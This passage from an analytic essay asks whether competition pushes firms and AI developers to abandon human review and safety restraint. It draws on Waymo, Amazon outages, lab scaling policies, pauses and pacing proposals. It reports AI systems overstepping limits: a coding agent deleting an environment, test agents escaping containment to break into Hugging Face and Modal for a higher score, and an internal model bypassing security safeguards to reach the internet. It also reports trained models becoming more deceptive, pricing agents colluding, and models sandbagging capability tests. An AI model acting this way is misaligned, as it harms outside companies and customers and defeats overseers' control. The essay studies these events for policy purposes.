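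Waymo kept growing. It gave about 14 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and in February 2026 it raised money at a valuation of $126 billion. But in December 2025 it recalled its software because some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

The more careful company clearly did better, but it's much less clear that the company with more human review did. Waymo began carrying the public with nobody at the wheel in 2020, before Cruise did. Cruise had a large staff helping its cars remotely, and the *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that these workers intervened every two and a half to five miles. Tesla put an employee in each car when it started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, and at the end of that year its service was still far smaller than Waymo's.

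Uber put a person in the driver's seat of its test cars to watch the road and take over when needed, which is the most direct form of human review. In March 2018 one of the cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona while the operator was looking at a phone. American accident investigators blamed both the operator's inattention and Uber's failure to guard against it. A rival that looked only at staffing would have concluded that Uber supervised its cars closely.

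The leading company, Waymo, is among those with the fewest people watching each car. It could carry passengers without a driver because it had done its human checking earlier, during years of testing, much of it with a trained driver aboard. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for audits over constant approval, but it also gives some support to the claim that firms with a person in every loop will lose.

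Waymo still keeps remote workers available to answer requests from its cars. The cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a worker. When a power cut on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, so many cars requested confirmation at once that a queue formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo said that it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was young, and that it was changing them to suit its present size. Growth was enough to make Waymo loosen a human check, even though no rival had overtaken it.

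### Agents that compete for customers

Cars and trading programs have narrow jobs. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how competition affects systems that write and persuade. They trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win contests for buyers, voters and social media users. Depending on the task, a model wrote a sales pitch for a real product, a campaign message for a real candidate or a post about a real news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, then each read two competing versions, gave their thoughts and chose one.

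El and Zou tried two ways of training the models on these choices. The first taught the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. The second, which they call text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. They then ran the trained models against the untrained originals on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories per task, and had a stronger model look for false and harmful content. The results for text feedback were as follows.

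| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

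False content became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch, for instance, described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. The effect on sales also appeared in a separate test with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

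However, winning and lying did not always increase together. On social media, the trained Llama model won more contests while making fewer false claims. In sales, the trained Qwen model misdescribed products about 40% more often and gained almost nothing from it.

Nobody reviewed either side's messages, so the experiment didn't directly test whether a firm with human review would have lost. The trained Llama sales model made false pitches 2.6% of the time. If a reviewer had blocked all of them and the firm had lost every one of those contests, it would still have won at least 53.3% of the total. Most of its advantage came from pitches that an honest reviewer would have approved.

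The same calculation for Llama's election messages gives 48.5%, so we can't rule out that the candidate would have lost the lead by being honest. This is the worst case, in which every false message had won and its replacement lost. Neither figure includes the reviewer's pay or any delay, and both cover only the falsehoods that the checking model detected.

Other experiments have agents compete for profit. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over many rounds. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions raised or lowered those prices. The higher prices increased both firms' profits at their customers' expense. In formal models of price competition, firms also earn more when their agents compete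 less aggressively.

A person reviewing for the firm's benefit might have seen nothing to correct in these agents' prices, or in a sales pitch that exaggerated a little and sold well. In both experiments much of the harm falls on people outside the firm, so a firm could keep human review, approve the profitable behaviour and lose no business. Whether review protects those people depends on what the firm tells its reviewers to look for.

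### Amazon's outages

In March 2026 Amazon appeared to become the first very large company to restore human sign-off because of failures involving AI. Its shopping site had gone down several times, once for about six hours, during which customers couldn't check out or see prices. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a *Financial Times* report that drew on an internal email and a briefing the newspaper had obtained. The briefing described a "trend of incidents" linked to changes engineers had made with AI. From then on, according to the report, junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague's approval for any such change.

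Amazon denied much of this. It told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that it did not require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. According to a Wharton School account of the outages, Amazon said the one AI-related incident happened because an engineer acted on inaccurate information. If that is right, a rule about AI-written code would not have prevented it.

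An earlier failure at Amazon is a better example. eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after its coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated an entire environment. Amazon did not accept that AI was the cause. It blamed access permissions that somebody had set too broadly, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. But it also said it had since added a human check, making review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems.

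The added check covers access to live systems, where mistakes are expensive, and leaves agents free to write code elsewhere. It doesn't seem to have slowed Amazon overall. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that one AWS team took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. In November 2026 the company revised its guidelines for engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI they use. One team's speed doesn't show that review causes little delay across a company of that size, and Amazon is so large that a modest loss of speed might take years to affect its competitive position.

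Sign-off also works only if the person who signs can see the fault. In a survey of 200 engineering leaders by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, 94% rated AI-written code as better than human code at review, but 78% said it had led to more incidents once in use. paddo, who reports these figures, points out that nobody has matched individual reviewed changes with later failures, so the survey can't show that reviewers missed the faults. It does suggest that a firm may need to have people watch new code in operation as well as read it.

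Other firms may still require approval but no longer have a person give it. In September 2026, GitHub, the most widely used site for sharing code, began letting its AI system Copilot approve changes as well as comment on them (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*). A company can now require approval for every change, follow that rule without exception, and still release code that no human has read.

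## What have AI developers done when restraint met competition?

AI developers are the best-documented recent case of restraint among direct rivals, so they are a good place to look for what companies do when a competitor gains on them. They compete for the same customers, publish rules about when they will hold back, and announced several pauses and delays in 2026. But delaying a model is different from having people check work. A developer that delays gives up an earlier start on its next model, while customers can keep using its existing ones. That loss is a poor guide to what a deploying firm loses by requiring human review, a rule it can relax at any time.

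### Policies that mention rivals

Several large developers have policies that require stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, which could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier. If a model has "Critical" capability, which could open up new ways of causing such harm, OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

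OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds a provision about competitors. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only after confirming that the risks had really changed, and only if it judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

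Dupleix defended his wars similarly, arguing that any prince he turned away would get troops from the British. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI protects fewer people by refusing to provide it. But the last condition limits this reasoning. Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a model at 4. OpenAI could drop to 5 but not to 4. If the rival had the same rule, it could not respond by dropping to 3. Two companies with this rule therefore can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but a careless company without it could lead the others to lower theirs almost to its own level.

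Anthropic made a larger change the following year. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, regardless of what rivals were doing.

The third version took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer includes that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the risk of catastrophe depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *Time*, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that it made no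 sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix lists three situations in which its commitments depend on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
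| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' protections, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on competitors. The appendix contains no commitment to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation the argument about competition describes. But in an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy does not require it.

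The second commitment in the table resembles the conditional instructions that economists have proposed for rival firms' agents, under which each holds back only if the other does. It gives careful competitors some assurance that Anthropic will not undercut them. But it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in.

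Competition was also only one reason for the change. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Some protections required at later levels also seemed beyond what any single company could achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A company that promised to pause until it had such security might never be able to resume.

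The same announcement contains some evidence that moderate restraint was feasible. Anthropic had introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It did this alone and "at reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also followed its example, adopting broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first in 2023.

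So Anthropic kept the less demanding part of its promise and withdrew the more demanding part before it had to make sacrifices for it. It acknowledges in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In the four-step argument, a principal stops restraining its agents after a rival has taken something from it. Anthropic weakened its commitment because it expected a rival to take something from it, so we can't tell whether keeping the promise would have been ruinous.

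### Warnings and a break-in

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might be getting close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. The proposal followed from the February policy, because if a lone pause mostly hands the lead to less careful developers, a company that wants a pause has to persuade the others to join. More than a thousand employees of AI companies described the same competitive pressure in a July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

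Also in June, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too, as Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Anthropic did not choose this restraint, but the episode gives some idea of what a short absence costs. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, still grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July. The interruption may have slowed that growth, but it plainly did not ruin the company.

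On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had escaped from a closed environment and broken into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents were trying to get a higher score. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

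The economic damage was minimal, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but it fell on companies that had no part in the test. OpenAI did bear some of the consequences. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced the company to pause model training. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The lawsuit could make the company pay for more of the harm, but it came four months after the attack.

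Business customers do not seem to have punished OpenAI. On 3 September, about six weeks after disclosing the break-in, it released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. According to the Reuters report *Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (Wang, Hu and Vinn, 2026), Astra accounted for about 13% of AI spending in data from Ramp, a platform that tracks corporate spending, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. In one September week, users of OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

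These sales are weak evidence of what the August pause cost OpenAI. Astra came out only sixteen days after the pause was announced, so most of the work on it must already have been done, and a pause in training mainly delays later models. The figures are better evidence about whether carelessness is punished. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and regulators to punish failures that people can see and trace, and this one was unusually easy to see and trace. A state government did respond, but customers kept buying, perhaps because the agents had attacked someone other than them.

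### A call to slow down and a new rival model

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, nine days after the release of Astra. He wrote that developers had to improve their models more slowly. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, he wrote, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months.

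Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first, giving outside evaluators such as METR roughly the same access as employees. This may take staff time and reduce a company's secrecy, but it does not delay a model. The steps that would have limited the pace of development needed other companies or governments to take part. Amodei argued that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that he expected a company to lose some if it slowed down alone.

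The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed with Amodei by that evening, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on, had argued against slowing down two days earlier. Agreeing with Amodei required little of his rivals, because he had not asked any of them to stop a particular project by a particular date. Altman did confirm that day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, and said that safety concerns made it a bad time to do so.

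Six days after the essay, Wang and colleagues reported for Reuters, citing three sources, that Anthropic was considering the release of a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. One source added that the company was still evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Anthropic declined to comment. The report is good evidence that Anthropic felt competitive pressure, but much weaker evidence that it relaxed its restraint in response, because it does not claim that the company had brought a release date forward or shortened its tests.

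Investors disagreed about how serious the pressure was. Shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares, some were reconsidering whether it was still the leading supplier of AI to businesses. Others pointed out that large companies take a long time to change suppliers, and expected the lead to change hands repeatedly as developers released new models. That expectation conflicts with Anthropic's forecast that an early advantage in AI could compound into a lasting one, but the forecast concerned AI that speeds up AI research, while the investors were talking about sales of current products. A company could lose and regain customers several times before a lasting research lead appeared.

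OpenAI was the next to stop, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. When it resumed, OpenAI no longer gave models live internet access during frontier training.

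OpenAI's pause is a weaker counterexample to the argument about competition than it first appears. OpenAI stopped even though it had just overtaken its main rival on some measures and that rival was reportedly considering a new release. But it also had selfish reasons to stop, because its model had just broken through the company's own security, and especially because a similar failure had made headlines two months earlier. Some of the pause was therefore ordinary repair work, and OpenAI might have lost more by continuing.

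The pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. Neither company went long without a new product, whatever it gave up in the autumn.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company was holding back in several ways. News reports sometimes conflated these measures, which affect different models.

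The best-known example is Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company pushed back the start for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and make the finished model harder to steal. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company's current models stayed available.

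Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the company's misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm, were not yet good enough for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This pause had no fixed end and had already delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

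Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait much longer.

Anthropic's least noticed change, reassigning staff, may set it back the most. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Many of them came from the teams that build its models. If the moves are permanent, they may slow model development for years after the six-week delay ends.

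Amodei said that no security incident had caused the decision, which makes it a clearer case of restraint than OpenAI's pauses. But Anthropic also had a reputation to repair. Nolan writes that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. If safety helps Anthropic recruit, losing its good name among safety researchers also hurts its ability to compete.

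Amodei believes that restraint can help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. This would weaken the first step of the argument about competition, since restraint would attract staff as well as slow a company down. However, Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that it may mislead because a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to name a safety practice whether or not it affected the decision.

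OpenAI responded the same day with an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, that proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz does not report a matching delay by OpenAI. She writes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

### Why did Anthropic's shares rise?

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement. Slightly later that morning they were up about 8% at $98.85, according to a Reuters figure cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. The shares should have fallen if investors had expected Anthropic to lose the market to OpenAI because of the delay.

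The rise counts against the idea that markets always punish restraint, but it is not good evidence that they reward it. The share price was so volatile that an 8% move in one morning was not unusual. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, and the figures imply that they had recovered to about $91.50 before the announcement, a rise of more than $8 for other reasons. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune, or roughly $120, so they rose by about another fifth in the four days after the initial jump.

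Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them, and some experts dismissed them, but the rumours could have made the company look further ahead than investors had thought.

Even if the delay did cause the rise, investors may have had reasons that would not apply to a longer delay. A training run is very expensive, and in September Wang and colleagues had found that investors were increasingly concerned about when AI companies would make a profit. The delay also reduced the chance of an accident like OpenAI's, or of another order to take models off the market. A company could therefore profit from a six-week delay and still lose heavily from a year-long one.

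### How much did the delay hold back?

Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the six-week training delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Their median estimate was two to three days, less than a tenth of the delay itself, although they think their forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland (2026) points out in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so a run that begins in January may produce a better model than one that began in November.

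The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up, because it applies to each new frontier model. If the rule stays in force throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving itself, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. However, Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He imagines that Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Six such waits would add up to 84 days if all other work stopped during them. In practice researchers would keep working with older models, which presumably helps to explain why Lifland's estimates are lower.

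Estimates this small are weak evidence for either side of the debate about competition. If the delay barely slows Anthropic's progress, the company's survival will not show that a developer can withstand substantial restraint. Two or three days of lost progress would also be a poor explanation if Anthropic lost customers in 2027. But the commercial cost could be larger than the estimate suggests, because Lifland's figure measures when dangerous capabilities arrive. Customers might still have to wait six weeks longer for the next Claude, and they could try a rival's model in the meantime.

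### Moonshot removes an ability

A developer can also release a model on time but make it less capable, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

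Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the company gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have made. An attacker would still find the new model far more useful than the old one.

Moonshot kept its position despite the sacrifice. The company published the model's weights on 4 November, so anyone can download and run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December it led all open-weight models on a general index of AI progress. Most customers choose a model for its general ability, so a developer can probably weaken one dangerous skill without losing many of them, though security companies that need a model to find flaws in software might go elsewhere. Because the weights are public, other people can try to teach the model what Moonshot left out.

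This selective restraint is closer to what firms deploying AI do when they require human review only for refunds or access to live systems. The company accepts a small disadvantage where the danger is greatest and competes as hard as before on everything else. This works less well when customers want the dangerous ability itself. For example, a model that writes excellent code is usually also good at finding weaknesses in code.

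### How large would a loss have to be?

Anthropic's revenue grew so fast in 2026 that a substantial loss could have gone unnoticed. It rose from $9 billion to $65 billion in seven months, an average of about 33% a month. If an act of restraint had cost the company 5% of its revenue, it would have been only five or six days behind its previous path, which nobody outside the company could detect from occasional rounded figures. If growth had stopped for six weeks, revenue would have been about a third lower, and people would probably have noticed. Losses between these extremes could easily be mistaken for the effect of a price change or a rival's new product.

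It is also too early to look for some of the losses. Anthropic's training delay was less than a week old in early December. Any sales the company loses because of the delay will be of a model it has not begun to train, so the losses will show up in 2027 at the earliest. By then OpenAI and Google will have released models of their own, and it will be hard to tell whether Anthropic lost sales because of the delay or because of the quality of those models.

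The comparison also lacks an unrestrained rival. The government restricted both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer, OpenAI paused in August and September, and Anthropic delayed its training in November. When both sides hold back within a few months of each other, even for different reasons, neither has much chance to take what the other gives up. Dupleix's recall raises a similar difficulty, because the British at Bombay also held back for a time.

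Most of these accounts come from the companies themselves, which have good reason to publicise a pause and to keep quiet about a shortened safety test. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term and sometimes does not, and that outsiders can't always see when circumstances have left it little choice. More convincing evidence of restraint would be a developer skipping a whole generation of models while an equally strong rival released one, and no leading developer did that in 2026.

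## What would let a firm restrain its agents without losing ground?

A firm that restrains its agents loses ground only if a rival gains by leaving its own unrestrained. Laws and agreements can remove that gain by making the rival restrain its agents too. Courts and insurers can make the rival pay for the harm its agents do, and a marketplace can stop rewarding whoever acts first. A firm can also choose checks that put it at less of a disadvantage, whatever its rivals do.

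### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to impose human oversight on every competitor in a market. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the rule as it has stood since July 2026. Companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems and put them on the market must design them so that people can oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, override its output and stop it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces a separate duty for firms that deploy these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

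Very little of this makes an AI agent wait. The act requires oversight, which is broader than human review, so a trained employee who watches a system and can stop it may be enough. The exception is biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a name. Article 14, as quoted by the consultancy DATUREX, bars a deploying firm from acting on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. A company in that market can't legally undercut a careful rival by skipping the check.

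The act also leaves out most of the agents that firms now use to compete. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services. AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices also counts as high-risk. An agent that writes code or sets shoe prices normally does not.

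Firms in the high-risk categories were due to comply in August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Cooley, another law firm, gives 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. It also says that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. This grace period could favour early sellers, because a competitor that enters the market after the deadline has to comply from the start.

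Companies can also comply with such a duty formally without achieving its purpose. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that this focus on providers does not adequately address the bias, because the bias also depends on a system's design and the conditions in which people use it. For example, an employee who has to approve 400 cases in a morning may know about automation bias and still approve them without reading them.

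European judges have at least shown that they can find an automated decision where a human nominally decides. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used to decide on loans. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, but the court held that the score itself counted as an automated decision under data protection law if the bank drew strongly on it.

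### The White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI developers, but on 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team test the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and have independent board members oversee the whole arrangement.

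The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

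Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary, though Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Wheeler (2026) writes in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

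The accord therefore does little to offset a faster rival's advantage. It spreads the expense of an audit across six competitors, but an audit is cheap for companies this large. A cautious developer fears losing time, and no signatory has promised to delay a model if its auditor finds a problem. Companies that did not sign, including Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer, have promised nothing.

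### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, employees at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition urging the US government to back work with other countries on the rules and technology that a deliberate slowdown would require. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. More than 1,200 people had signed by the time Axios reported on the petition, and OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. A company could endorse it without slowing its own work, which may be why the petition attracted so much support.

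Amodei's proposals became stricter over the year. In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, with a government power to block the release of dangerous ones. His November essay extends the rules to models that a company uses only internally. Parekh summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

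1. a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use
2. testing by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block training as well as release
3. outside evaluators inside each company, on the model of bank supervisors
4. a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help to build the next one
5. capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching gains in safety and security

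Amodei wants the legal waiting period to last 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days on its own. The difference makes sense if competition is the main obstacle to a longer wait. Suppose a developer is 90 days ahead of a rival and has to wait 75 days before its new model can do research. Its lead could shrink to as little as 15 days if it waits alone, but it can expect to keep roughly the same lead if the rival has to wait too.

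The most detailed plan, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, has four options. The project's forecasters wrote it in about a week and call it tentative.

| Option | What it would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all computing power to serve customers on existing models | Companies can stockpile data for later training |
| Computing quotas | For example, 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes | Slows progress most at lower capability levels, where delay is less valuable |
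| Older research assistants | Use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier | Somebody has to decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below, for example, 1% a month | Assessors have to estimate that risk accurately |

The quotas would leave a company only 5% of its computing power for making its models more capable. A company might try to disguise more of that work as safety research, which an outsider would struggle to detect. The plan discourages this by making the company publish the results of its safety research. If it spent its safety quota on making its models more capable, its rivals would benefit from work it had paid for.

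The risk limit comes closest to what regulators want, because it lets a company move quickly when it can show that this is safe. But 1% a month is an enormous risk. If three companies each ran that risk independently for 17 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 40%. That is roughly the level to which the forecasters think the United States could reduce the total risk by itself while staying ahead of China. They put the risk at full speed at 75%. These numbers are illustrative, and the forecasters are highly uncertain about them.

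### How anyone would check

Under the quotas, auditors with as much access as a trusted employee would compare a company's claims with its computing records. A company could still evade the quotas by having outside customers generate training data and then buying it back, so the AI Futures Project would ban such purchases, along with training on customers' data. A company could also train a model to do badly on capability tests. Auditors could check for this by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether its scores suddenly jump.

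Companies may resist auditors who could leak their secrets, so AI systems could do some of the auditing, since their memories can be wiped afterwards. Whistleblowers would also help, especially if the penalties for cheating were harsh.

A deploying firm's human review is in one respect harder to verify than a processor count, because a log of 400 approvals doesn't prove that anyone read the 400 files.

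Checking another country is harder still. Governments might need monitoring equipment in each other's data centres, and they would worry about hidden data centres. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States should begin slowing down alone anyway. It estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. The United States could use some of that year for safety work and speed up again if China got too close.

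This plan would move competition from companies to countries and limit how long restraint could last. It depends on noticing in time that the lead has gone. China might adopt similar rules for its own reasons, and better security could make the lead last longer by preventing theft. But a government that expects to win may not want a bargain. The British cabinet refused the neutrality plan of 1753–55 for that reason, although both East India companies wanted it.

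### Why rivals can't simply agree

Companies that want to slow down together could sign a contract, but competition law may forbid it. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. An agreement by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to release nothing for six months would keep better products from customers, which these laws are meant to prevent.

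American courts have been unsympathetic to the defence that competition is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to bid against each other on price, because it thought low bids would lead to careless designs and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that the engineers could not exempt themselves by arguing that competition was bad for the public.

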